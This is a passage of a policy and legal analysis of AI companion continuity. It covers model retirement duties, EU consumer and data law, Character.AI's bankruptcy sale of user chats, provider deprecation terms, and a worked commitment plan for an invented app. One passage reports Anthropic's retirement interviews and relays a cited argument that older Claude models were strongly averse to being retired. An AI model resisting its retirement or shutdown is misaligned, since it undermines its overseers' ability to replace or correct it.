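| To warn | Reliance and induced vulnerability | The danger is too urgent to wait |
| To help with the transition | Induced vulnerability; contribution, for whatever the user supplied | The company has no money left and set none aside |
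| To preserve | Attachment to the particular and the model's possible interests, for the weights; contribution, for the user's data | The weights are too dangerous to store, or the user wants her data deleted |

The duty to warn is the easiest to defend. Someone who rejects Goodin's view of dependence can still accept this duty on Scanlon's grounds, and it places little burden on the provider. Preserving the old model would let the provider reverse a decision it came to regret, though it wouldn't help Carla on her first evening without Wendell.

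### Three users

If the app had sold Wendell to Carla as "a friend for life", she would have the strongest claim of any user, because the company would have deliberately assured her of the continuity it later withdrew. *Rights against erasure*, the law firm Hausfeld's summary of a paper by Giulia Trojano, notes that companies such as Replika promote companions as lifelong partners yet can alter or delete them at will. If such a slogan meant nothing, its only purpose was to mislead, so it would be a poor defense to say that nobody takes slogans literally, though the company might fairly add that a sensible buyer knows companies fail.

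On a fair reading, the company must keep Wendell running as long as it can do so at a reasonable cost. If it can't, it owes Carla a refund, plenty of time to say goodbye and whatever she needs to rebuild him. It should also stop making the promise. Lange would apply the same test to what the companion says, so a provider that lets Wendell tell Carla he will always be there should either be willing to keep that promise or design him not to make it.

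Joel began asking a general assistant, not a companion app, about his divorce, and after a year he thinks of it as a friend. His provider never promised him a companion, so the argument from reliance is weak. But the provider can't claim to be surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly acknowledged that people use general assistants this way. Lange holds that a provider in this position must either discourage people from using its assistant as a companion or accept reduced versions of a companion company's duties.

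Steering comes too late for Joel, because an assistant that suddenly became distant would be exactly the change he dreads. The provider owes him notice and practical help with moving, but not indefinite access. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports Lai's suggestion that this help could include optional legacy access, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to the next model.

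Priya, a freelance translator, feels no affection for the model she uses, but she has spent two years adapting her instructions to how it responds. Lai treats this kind of dependence separately from attachment. On Lange's account, people who rely on an office program are disappointed when it fails, but nobody has wronged them. The provider could still wrong Priya by breaking a promise about how long the model will be available. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson understood a promise as an invitation to plan around what someone will do, and held that breaking it is wrong because of the loss that follows. If the provider announced that the model would stay until December and withdrew it in June, Priya could lose contracts because she had believed the announcement. The provider would then have wronged her whether or not she was fond of the model.

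Priya's loss is easier to price than Carla's or Joel's, so a period of overlap and some compensation could cover most of it, but she may be no more able than they are to get either. Wu points out that large organisations can often protect themselves through contracts and technical resources, while individuals and small firms usually can't. A bank that used the same model could negotiate a guaranteed period of access, but Priya has to accept the standard terms.

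## What the law requires when a digital product is changed, ended or sold

Consumer law can override a provider's standard terms, but it would probably do little for Priya, because most of it protects people who buy something for private use and she uses the model for work. Carla and Joel are better protected, at least if they live in the European Union. Neither the EU nor the United States gives them a general right to keep an old model, but they may have a right to be warned, to end the contract and to get a copy of some of their data. They also benefit from security and safety rules that legislators wrote for other purposes.

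### When a provider may change a paid service

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, usually called the Digital Content Directive, comes closest to regulating model updates. Its Article 19 covers changes to a digital service that a company supplies over time, such as a companion subscription. Suppose Carla lives in Dublin and has paid for a year in advance, and her provider wants to replace the model behind Wendell.

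Article 19 sets conditions only on changes that go beyond what is needed to keep the service "in conformity", meaning in line with the contract and with what a consumer can reasonably expect of such a service. The provider must supply the updates that conformity requires, including security updates. A new model that is merely cheaper to run goes beyond what conformity requires. A model retrained to notice signs of self-harm is a harder case, because a customer might reasonably expect any companion to notice such signs. If a court agreed, the provider could make that change without giving Carla the right to leave.

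For other changes, the provider has to meet these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
- The provider tells the consumer about it clearly.
- If the change would harm her use of the service in more than a minor way, the provider tells her "reasonably in advance" what will change, when, and what she can do about it. It must do so on a durable medium, such as an email she can keep.

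A clause that let the provider change anything for any reason would probably fail the first condition. But the directive's preamble includes "other important operational reasons" among its examples of valid reasons, and a provider that needed the chips for a newer model could probably rely on that. Whether a provider meets the condition therefore depends mostly on how well its contract is drafted.

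If the harm is more than minor, Carla can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. If the provider wrote to her on 1 March and replaced the model on 15 March, she would have until 14 April, so she could talk to the new Wendell for a month before deciding. She would also get back what she had paid for the remaining months, which would be €90 if the year had cost €120 and she left after three months.

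She loses this right if the provider lets her keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and the old version remains in conformity, which it probably wouldn't if it had a serious fault. A company that meets these conditions owes no refunds, so the directive gives companies a reason to offer legacy access. Article 19 doesn't specify how long the old version must stay available, so a company might offer it for three months and then argue that its eventual removal was a separate change with its own notice.

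#### What remains untested

Courts have not yet settled whether a change of personality counts as harm to a consumer's "use" of a service. According to the preamble, the assessment should be objective and consider the service's nature and purpose and the features normal for its type. That helps Carla if she bought Wendell from an app that advertised his personality. Joel's provider could argue that a general assistant is for answering questions, and that the new model answers them better. Carla's grief would not decide either case, but a blind comparison of old and new replies might be useful evidence.

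The scope of the word "modification" needs some interpretation, and it is one of the main questions in *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), an article in a Portuguese law journal. On a plain reading, the word covers more than new weights, because Article 19 applies to changes to the service, and a rewritten system prompt or a new routing rule can change the service as much as a new model does. A company that altered Wendell's instructions without telling anyone could then be in breach, but Carla would find it hard to prove because she can't see the instructions.

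"Reasonably in advance" is just as open to interpretation. The 15 days' notice that ChatGPT subscribers got before GPT-4o's retirement might be reasonable for someone who used it to tidy up emails, but too short for someone with two years of conversations to save. Member states can't settle this by requiring, say, 90 days, because the European Union fully harmonised its rules on modification, so they can't add stricter ones. *Digital content and services*, a guide from Finland's European Consumer Centre (ecc.fi), explains that member states still control compensation for harm. Whether Carla could claim anything for distress therefore depends on where she lives.

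The directive also gives some protection to people who use a free companion, since it generally covers consumers who supply personal data instead of money. In practice, a right to leave gives them little, because they could already leave and have no money to get back.

Article 19 covers changes to a service but not its closure. If the provider shut Wendell down, Carla would have to rely on her contract, national law and the EU's older rules against unfair terms. Under those rules, a term may be unfair if it lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when it has no serious grounds for doing so.

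### Getting the character and the conversations out

Carla might be able to recover some of her content as well as a refund. When a consumer ends a contract under the directive, Article 16 lets her retrieve content she provided or created that isn't personal data. The company must supply it free of charge, within a reasonable time and in a common machine-readable format. Carla's description of the retired bookbinder from Leeds seems to qualify. The company can refuse content that has no use outside its own service, so it might withhold a setting that only its app can read.

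The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, which is most of what Carla told Wendell. Its right to data portability lets her receive the data she has provided in a format another company's software can read. She can use this right without waiting for an update or cancelling her subscription. European regulators interpret "provided" to include data a company observes about someone, but not data it infers.

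That distinction divides the contents of a companion's memory. Carla has the right to move her message saying that her sister had stopped answering. She probably has no such right over a note in which the software concluded that she fears being abandoned, although she can get a copy under the GDPR's separate right of access. Wendell's replies are also a difficult case, because she didn't provide them. She can probably get the replies that concern her through an access request, but the company doesn't have to supply them in a format that another app could load.

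These rights let a European user get most of the log she would need to rebuild a companion, but she has no legal claim to the model's weights or the provider's own instructions.

### Support periods, games and licences

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires makers of connected products and software to fix security vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period. The period must be at least five years, unless people would expect to use the product for less time. Makers must show buyers the month and year it ends. FTC staff could not find this information for most of the devices they checked. Makers must also supply security fixes separately from changes to functions where technically feasible.

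The act would cover a robot like Moxie, and probably also a companion app together with the servers it depends on. It protects users against attackers but doesn't restrict changes to how a companion behaves. A maker could patch every vulnerability in Wendell's app for five years and still replace his model twice a year. The act also makes some forced migrations easier. A software maker may limit security fixes to the newest version if people on older versions can move to it free of charge and without new equipment. Someone who stayed on the old version could then stop receiving fixes.

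Game players have asked for something closer to what Carla wants. In 2024 the French publisher Ubisoft shut down the servers for *The Crew*, a racing game, and people who had bought it could no longer play it, even alone. The Stop Killing Games campaign then launched a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition asking the European Commission for a law that would require publishers to leave games playable when they end support, but not to keep servers running forever. The organisers collected well over a million verified signatures, so the Commission must give a reasoned reply, but it does not have to propose a law. In 2025 the British government said in response to a parallel petition that it had no plans to change consumer law on the subject.

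Even if the campaign got everything it asked for, the rule would fit AI companions badly. A publisher can often keep a game playable by removing its need to contact a server, but an AI provider would have to release the model's weights or supply a substitute system, as Embodied did with OpenMoxie, and a substitute might not sound like Wendell.

Since January 2025, California has barred sellers from using words like "buy" for a digital film, book, app or game they can later take away, unless they tell the customer that the purchase is a licence or have her acknowledge this. The law exempts subscriptions that give access only while they last, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary companion plan. It is more likely to cover a one-off payment for "lifetime" access, which some companion apps have sold. The disclosure would correct a customer's false impression before the sale, but the company could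 still take the companion away.

The European Commission may go further in a planned Digital Fairness Act, which would target manipulative design, addictive features and difficult subscription cancellations. It consulted the public in 2025 and put a proposal on its work programme for the end of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the text, and companies would get time to comply, so the Act is unlikely to help Carla with an update in the next year or two.

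### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

Two American states have laws written specifically for AI companions. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires providers to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a person. California's took effect in January 2026. It imposes a similar duty on self-harm, requires providers to disclose that the companion is artificial where someone could be misled, and adds protections for users the provider knows are minors. Californians who suffer an injury from a violation can sue.

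As enacted, neither law has rules on updates, retirement, notice of closure, or export. China's measures have gaps, but they do require a provider to tell users before it ends a service.

The American laws affect continuity indirectly, because the crisis duties apply to whatever version a company is running. A provider that kept an old model for a few devoted users would still need a working crisis protocol for them, probably a filter or a router. Safety or legal compliance already accounted for half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues compared, and these laws will probably cause more.

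### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A right to a refund or a notice is worth much less if the provider has run out of money. Character.AI's failure in 2026 is the largest test so far of what happens to companions in that situation. Its maker, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts, often by selling what it owns. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character Technologies owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. Families who said its chatbots had harmed their children were also suing it.

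The Character.ai app almost found no buyer. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the poor response to fear of lawsuits and regulators. Disney had offered $20 million, but only for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the sale therefore ran on two tracks, the second covering the app, brand and user base. If nobody had bid on the second track, parts of the technology could have stayed in use at Disney while every user lost their companion.

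On 14 November, a month after the filing, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder. The firm offered $10 million in cash and promised to take on some liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the firm had existed for one day and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the firm's financial backer secret. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, identifies the owner as Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund.

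Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, so neither was final as of 5 December. The company expected to complete them around the end of the month and had named Immersive Holdings as the backup bidder for the main sale.

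#### The dispute over the chats

Most of the legal argument has been about privacy. Under American bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy on the day of the filing forbids it to pass on personal information, the company can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it. The court may approve the sale only after an independent ombudsman has been appointed, and only if nobody has shown that the sale would break other laws.

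This makes the history of Character.AI's policy important. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. The office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had revised it on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. It asked what the company had told users about a sale in earlier versions. The company maintained that its policy permits the transfer.

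But according to the same filing, when users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it said it wouldn't share anything without their "explicit permission". Few users would have checked that reply against the policy. If Wendell had told Carla the same thing, she might have spoken more freely about her sister's troubles, and a stranger could now buy what she said.

At the end of October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. In November the court ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist. The ombudsman must report on the privacy problems and propose protections before any assets are sold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

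The bidder's contract suggests why her report could matter. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the version signed on 16 November required a court order that let the chats move without anyone's further consent and found the buyer not liable for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots. Character.AI made some promises about consent and children, but they expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about privacy or safety after the sale.

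The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law bars the sale of users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and those that users wrote as minors, and that nobody can take over the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. In an earlier notice, 40 of them had warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

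Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs is not a data buyer and will continue to run the platform. The company said user information would transfer with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that no under-18 accounts or their data would transfer.

The company is right that relational continuity requires transferring the chats. But to run the service, the buyer only needs to hold the chats and use them to generate replies, not to resell them or use them for something else. The court could allow the transfer and limit the buyer to running the service, which would protect both the companions and their users' privacy.

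The continuity argument is also weaker for people who have stopped using the app. The attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts, while the US Trustee's filing gives 12 million monthly users worldwide. Unless many people hold several accounts, at least nine million American accounts are idle in a typical month, and their owners have no active companion for the transfer to protect. The buyer could ask these people whether they want their chats to move and delete the chats of anyone who doesn't reply. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Smalley, would go further and require everyone's consent. That would protect privacy better, but an active user who missed the email might lose her companion, as the bereaved woman in China did when she missed her app's closing notice.

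#### What would survive the sale

The company's announcement treats the platform as one thing, but its parts could have different fates.

| Part | Under the announced sale | What could still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Continues under a new owner | The announcement gives no minimum period |
| Models | Pass to the new owner | The owner may replace them, or a court may exclude some |
| Characters | Remain available to adult users | Their voices, if the models change |
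| Chats | Adults' histories move; those of under-18 accounts don't | Minors' records, and adults' control over later uses |

If the court approved the sale on these terms, adult users would keep technical continuity. Relational continuity would depend on the new owner, which could replace the models in January. A European user might still be able to leave with a refund under Article 19, but an American user would have no equivalent right.

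An earlier promise from Character.AI, such as a guarantee to run a particular model until 2028, would have made little difference here. A company in Chapter 11 can generally reject a contract that still requires work from both sides, and a buyer can often choose which contracts to take over. Users would then have a claim for money, and would mostly wait with the other creditors for a share of whatever was left. A commitment backed by money held outside the company would be harder to undo.

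Excluding minors' accounts from the transfer protects children from one risk, but it leaves their records behind. Character.AI had already stopped minors from having open-ended chats in 2025, so few would lose a companion they were still talking to. But a user who turns 18 next spring could find that the chat history she hoped to return to was not transferred. The exclusion would also miss children who registered as adults, unless the company has identified them another way.

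#### When a privacy remedy removes the model

The attorneys general also asked the court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, supports this request and urges the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains on users' interactions. Deleting a child's chats from a database wouldn't necessarily remove them from a model's weights, and researchers can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model.

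The FTC has required companies to destroy AI models, which stops them from profiting from data they shouldn't have used. In 2022 it secured an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with data from children under 13. It had earlier made a similar demand of Everalbum, a photo app that used people's images to develop face recognition.

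Applying the same remedy to Character.AI would also affect adults who had done nothing wrong. If a model behind their companions had learned from a child's unlawfully collected conversations, destroying it would change all those companions. The company could train a replacement without the disputed data, but it would have new weights and so, probably, a new voice. The adults' attachment to their companions does little to justify letting a buyer keep benefiting from what children confided, but it is a better reason to find out which models are affected before removing any. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told the buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from, so the court may be able to spare models that never used the disputed chats and give users of the others time to prepare.

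## What a continuity commitment can contain

The law entitles Carla to a warning and perhaps a refund, so whether she can keep Wendell any longer depends on what her provider chooses to promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published terms for withdrawing models, but mostly for developers and business customers. A commitment useful to Carla would also have to cover her memories, Wendell's character, and what happens if the model proves dangerous or the company runs out of money.

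### Anthropic's stored models and Claude Opus 3

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights allows Anthropic to bring an old model back, but it has not promised to do so.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its retirement and store the transcripts, but it did not promise to act on the model's wishes. It concedes that the interview's setting and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. Starlight (*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, 2026) argues that older Claude models were strongly averse to being retired, and suspects that newer ones are calmer because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. If so, a model's calm in an interview would be weak evidence that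 it has no objection.

The company went further with Claude Opus 3, a March 2024 model whose playful, philosophical manner had won it devoted users. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app. Developers can apply for access, which Anthropic said it would grant liberally. The company also gave Opus 3 a newsletter because the model had asked in its interview for somewhere to share its "musings".

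A subscriber with a companion on Opus 3 could therefore keep using it after the model was retired. Someone on the free plan would have had to start paying, and someone whose companion ran in another company's app depended on that company to apply for access. This treatment is generous, but Anthropic set no end date for the access, so users can't plan for when it might end. Anthropic also made no commitment to do the same for other models, because its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

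### Notice periods for developers

A notice period is worth much less if the provider can shorten it for models that people already use. In September 2024 Anthropic promised developers at least six months' notice before it retired any model newer than the Claude 1 family, and guaranteed that each would stay available until a set date. Both promises covered the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic kept that model available past its guaranteed date of June 2025, but gave developers only 76 days' notice before retiring it in October. Anthropic now gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release.

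OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, including the chat-tuned versions that a companion app might well prefer. Previews may get only two weeks. OpenAI can move faster if "safety or compliance concerns" require it, but it doesn't define how serious a concern must be.

OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but three for the dated versions of GPT-4o, which will shut down on 14 January 2027. The GPT-4o versions appear to be generally available models, and a user on OpenAI's community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI may classify them differently, but its schedule doesn't explain the shorter period.

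Google often sends requests for an old model to a newer one instead of letting them fail. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and replaced it on 8 October, redirecting requests on the day it announced the change. On 18 September, Google told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would run until further notice. It deprecated two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, 45 days later, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

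| Model | Who loses it | Warning | What happens to requests or chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Developers | 6 months | They fail from 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Developers | 3 months | They fail from 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Developers | 60 days | They fail from 22 January 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Developers | 29 days | Google redirected them on 1 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT subscribers | 15 days | OpenAI moved them to newer models in February 2026 |
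| Gemini 4 Argon | Developers | 14 days | Google redirects them from 15 December 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Developers | None | Google redirected them on 8 October 2026 |

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a silent redirection is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an error that the developer can't miss. This seems right for companions. If a small company had built Wendell on Gemini 3.7 Flash and overlooked the announcement, Carla would have noticed the new voice before the company did. But the redirection spares her an evening when Wendell doesn't answer, so the best arrangement would combine it with early notice.

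Under its published terms as of May 2026, Google's cloud service for businesses sets a model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version, and requests to a retired model usually produce an error.

### What consumers get

Consumers have looser terms than developers, even for the same model. ChatGPT users lost GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, but developers can use it until 1 April 2027. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells ChatGPT users that their earlier conversations can carry over to a new model and that the tone may change, but it sets no minimum notice period.

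Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* offers more practical advice, such as asking Claude to read the conversations a user enjoyed most and write instructions for itself based on them. The guide also warns that Anthropic has deprecated most models about a year after release. Carla could use both the advice and the warning, but neither obliges Anthropic to do anything.

Business customers may also be able to buy more time with a model. OpenAI invites developers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity, which in some cases lets them keep using a model after its shutdown date. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out models made by other companies. Its *Model lifecycle* says it lists a model's earliest end date where one applies. AWS says its older terms let a customer continue past the end date through a private arrangement with the model's maker. Some older models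 also have a period of extended access at a price the maker sets. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

Carla can't negotiate any of this herself. If the maker agreed, a small company could negotiate for several hundred people who wanted the same model and charge each of them a share of the cost.

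Companion apps have more reason to keep old versions. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025) that the company still ran a small model from 2020 for users who refused to leave it. She said the biggest user revolts had followed the biggest jumps between models, even when the new model was plainly smarter, and that a company may never be able to retire an old model completely.

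A small model from 2020 is cheap to run, so this doesn't show that an app could afford to do the same with a large one. A small number of users may be enough to justify keeping an old model. After Replika offered its earlier users the previous version in March 2023, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of those eligible had switched back, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. She said this the day after the announcement, so others may have switched later.

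Replika has also let users choose between models from one message to the next. Replika's *Introducing Advanced AI mode* describes a switch in the chat window that turns on a larger model for a limited number of messages. A user who finds the larger model too polished can turn it off, but Replika can still change either model.

### Eight possible promises

These practices mix several kinds of promise, and a provider that says it will "support users through the transition" could mean any of them. If the provider defines its promise exactly, people can check whether it kept its word.

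Notice is a message sent to each affected user a stated number of days before the old version becomes unavailable. It explains what will change and whether the change is permanent. An entry on a page for developers doesn't count, because Carla will never see it.

Fixed-term legacy access keeps the old version available alongside the new one until a stated date. Pinning a companion's version would mean keeping its instructions, memory software, routing, filters and speaking voice unchanged, as well as its weights. The speaking voice matters because a company can retire it separately. OpenAI will shut down two of its older speech models on 6 January 2027, and one developer posted a plea on its forum titled "familiar voices matter".

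An export of memory and character contains the complete conversations, the stored notes, the character description and the user's settings, in a documented format that other software can read. Screenshots do not meet this definition, and neither does a download that leaves out the notes.

A provider that promises to preserve the weights keeps a verified copy, along with the code and settings needed to run it, until a stated date. Releasing the weights for local use goes much further by giving users a copy they can run without the provider.

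In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the weights, code or money and must hand them over if a defined event occurs, such as the company closing. Businesses have long used escrow for the source code of software they depend on. Finally, a provider can promise a tested match, which means it won't call a successor equivalent to the old model until users have compared the two under published rules.

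| Promise | Loss it prevents | Main cost | Urgent safety fix | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Having no time to save things or say goodbye | Running the old version until the date | The provider may have to cut it to hours | Weak, because the company may not know its last day |
| Legacy access for a fixed term | A sudden change of voice | Chips and staff for the old model | A filter or router first, then withdrawal | Ends unless someone else pays for the servers |
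| Version pinning | Unannounced changes to any layer | The same, plus upkeep of old software | Direct conflict, so it needs an exception | Ends with the servers |
| Export of memory and character | Loss of the shared history | Building the export once, then a little upkeep | No conflict | Survives for anyone who has already downloaded it |
| Preservation of weights | Permanent loss of the voice | Cheap storage and good security | No conflict while nobody uses the model | Ends unless someone else has a copy |
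| Release for local use | Dependence on the provider | Trade secrets and possible misuse | The provider can't correct or recall copies | Survives |
| Escrow with a third party | Loss of the service or model through closure | The agent's fee and money set aside | The agent needs the power to refuse release | Survives if the assets are legally separate |
| Tested match | An unexpected change of character | Paying testers and perhaps delaying the launch | The provider must be free to change dangerous replies | No help |

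The last two columns conflict, because the company can't fix a copy that survives the company's failure. Escrow is a compromise, since an agent outside the company can hold a copy and still refuse to release it if it's dangerous. The choice of agent matters, because the agent has to judge the danger after the people who built the model have left.

Notice, export and preservation cost little, and they don't prevent safety fixes as long as the provider can shorten the notice in an emergency. A provider that owns its model has little excuse to omit them. Legacy access costs more, but it is the only one of the eight that gives most users time with both versions. Full pinning seems hard to justify for more than about a year, because the frozen software around the model would also need security fixes.

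### A blind test of the successor

Users may be sure that a new model sounds different from the old one even when the provider sincerely believes it sounds the same. A blind test can settle the narrower question of whether users can tell the two models apart.

Each volunteer would talk to their own companion on two evenings, for at least 20 messages each time. The old model would answer on one evening and the new one on the other, in random order. Both would have the same memories, character description and reply speed, and the software would not carry anything over from the first evening to the second. The volunteer would then say on which evening they had talked to the old companion.

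If nobody could tell, about half the answers would be right by chance. If a share *d* of users could always tell and the rest guessed, the expected proportion of right answers would be:

`p = 0.5 + d ÷ 2`

So if 10% of users could recognise the successor and the rest guessed, 55% of the answers would be right. To get good evidence that the share is below 10%, the provider could ask 1,000 volunteers for one answer each and pass the successor if no more than 523 are right. A successor that 10% of users could recognise would then pass less than 5% of the time, and an indistinguishable one would pass about 93% of the time.

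The test is strict enough that if 5% of users could tell the difference, the successor would fail slightly more often than it passed. A smaller test would be cheaper but couldn't distinguish these cases reliably. With 100 volunteers, for example, there would often be 55 right answers by chance even if nobody could recognise the successor.

A pass among all users could still hide a problem, because the 10% who noticed might be the people most attached to their companions. The provider should repeat the test with 1,000 of its most frequent users and require a pass in both groups.

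Careless volunteers are another problem, because random guessing would make any successor seem indistinguishable from the old model. To detect this, the provider could ask 200 more volunteers to compare the old model with one chosen to sound obviously different. If fewer than 130 answered correctly, the test would be void. Paying all 2,200 volunteers $20 each would cost $44,000. The provider would also have to publish every attempt, since a poor successor would eventually pass if the provider kept repeating the test.

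In an ordinary A/B test, a company gives some users a different model and compares the results. Kuyda says that a company can't do this with people who have formed attachments. That is a good reason to use volunteers who know about the test and can stop at any time. They will probably pay closer attention than usual, which makes the test harder to pass. But some of the most attached users may refuse to take part, and the company will learn little about them from the test.

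The test should also leave out conversations about self-harm and other emergencies, because the provider may want the new model to answer those differently. The provider needs a separate safety test to check whether those answers have improved.

Carla might recognise the new Wendell and like him just as well, so the company can still launch him if he fails the test, but it shouldn't tell her that nothing will change. Even if he passes, the company has a duty to tell her that he runs on a new model.

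### A commitment for an app with 200,000 users

Lantern is an invented companion app with 200,000 adult users, including Carla. It runs an open-weight model on rented chips, together with a small adapter that it trained to give the companions their manner. It must replace the model because the old server software will get no more security fixes after December 2027. The company could publish this timetable:

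| Date | What Lantern will do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Start the blind test |
| 1 March 2027 | Publish the result, write to every user by email and in the app, and let anyone try the successor |
| 1 June 2027 | Make the successor the default, but let existing users return to the old version with one tap at no extra charge |
| 1 September and 1 November 2027 | Remind everyone who still uses the old version |
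| 1 December 2027 | Withdraw the old version for good |
| 1 December 2030 | Stop guaranteeing that it keeps the old weights |

Between June and December, Lantern would not change the old version's instructions, memory software or speaking voice except to fix a security hole. Users could download their conversations, notes and character description throughout this period, and for 90 days after closing an account. Not charging for the old version would also help Lantern qualify for the Article 19 exception in the European Union.

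In its 1 March message, Lantern should say that it has no plans to bring the old version back, even though it will keep the weights, so that nobody waits for it.

The safety exception needs more detail than OpenAI's phrase about safety or compliance concerns. Lantern's could read:

> Lantern may restrict the old version before 1 December 2027 only if it finds that the version is causing serious harm or is likely to do so soon. Lantern will first block or redirect the dangerous conversations. It will withdraw the version only if serious danger remains. On the same day, it will tell users what it found. It will keep the export open and refund the unused part of any subscription a user cancels as a result. An outside reviewer will publish a decision within 14 days. If the reviewer finds the withdrawal unjustified, Lantern will restore the old version until the original closing date.

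Lantern would also place $1 million, or $5 per user, with an independent trustee. If the company failed, the trustee would use the money to keep the service running for 60 days. An escrow agent would hold the adapter, instructions and code, and would publish them if the service closed, unless the outside reviewer had found a serious danger in them.

#### A routine upgrade

Suppose 561 of the 1,000 volunteers in the general group identify the old model. That is above the pass mark of 523, and it suggests that about 12% of users, or 24,000 people, can tell the two models apart. Lantern goes ahead with the update but warns everyone that their companion may sound different.

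If 3% of users then return to the old version, as a low single-digit percentage of Replika's did, 6,000 people will share it. Under the earlier assumptions for an illustrative model, one group of chips can serve 10,000 users and costs about $220,000 a year. Lantern would need one group for the old version and a spare in case of breakdown. It would still need 20 groups for the other 194,000 users, as many as for all 200,000. Legacy access from June to December would therefore require two extra groups for about half a year, which would cost about $220,000, or $1.10 for each of Lantern's users.

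The extra cost would fall by half if 60,000 people stayed. They would fill six groups of chips and the successor would need only 14, so the spare group would be the only addition. This assumes that the two models cost the same to run. If the successor is cheaper, Lantern also gives up the saving on everyone who stays.

Carla has nine months from the first message to the closing date. She tries the successor in March, dislikes it and goes back to the old Wendell in June. In October she asks him to describe his manner, adds the description to her settings and finds the new version tolerable. Of the four risk factors from the study of 30 disruptions, Lantern handles communication and transition support well, but it can't remove relational discontinuity for someone who still wants the old Wendell in January.

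#### An urgent withdrawal

Suppose instead that on 10 July Lantern discovers that the old model sometimes encourages self-harm during long role-play. Within hours, it starts redirecting those conversations to the successor. Four days later, Lantern finds in testing that its router misses one in five dangerous conversations, so it withdraws the old model.

Carla loses the old Wendell 140 days early and gets no farewell. But she tried the successor in March, she can still download everything, and Lantern has told her the reason. She would be much worse off if the company had planned to introduce the successor only on the closing date.

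The outside reviewer's decision arrives by 28 July. The reviewer might find that Lantern could have limited the old version to short conversations, where the fault never appeared. Lantern could then restore it on those terms because it kept the weights. This arrangement is weaker because Lantern chooses and pays the reviewer. A fixed contract that Lantern can't end early would help, and so would a rule that the reviewer publishes the decision without Lantern's approval.

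#### A bankruptcy

If Lantern files for bankruptcy on 1 September 2027, its promise to run the old version until December may be worth little, like any promise from a company in Chapter 11. The stored weights could also disappear with the company.

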